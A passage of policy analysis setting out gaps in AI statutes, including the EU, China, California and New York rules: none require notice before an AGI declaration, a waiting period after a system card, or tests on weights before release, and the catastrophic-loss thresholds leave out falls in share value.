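Neither the four statutes nor China's Interim Measures require a developer to notify anyone before it declares AGI. The closest requirement is the EU's two-week notice, but a developer must give that notice when training passes a compute threshold, perhaps months before anyone considers making an announcement. The Commission would know that a large model existed but would learn of the declaration only when it became public.

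The laws also set no minimum time between publishing a system card and releasing the model. They don't guarantee defenders early access or require a developer to warn the public when it first suspects a dangerous ability, as OpenAI did with Astra. None specifies a test that weights must pass before publication, although the EU's duty to reduce systemic risk could make some open releases unlawful.

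California and New York also exclude a fall in share value from the property damage that can make a risk catastrophic. A mistaken announcement could cost investors hundreds of billions of dollars, and none of that loss would count toward the $1 billion threshold in either law.
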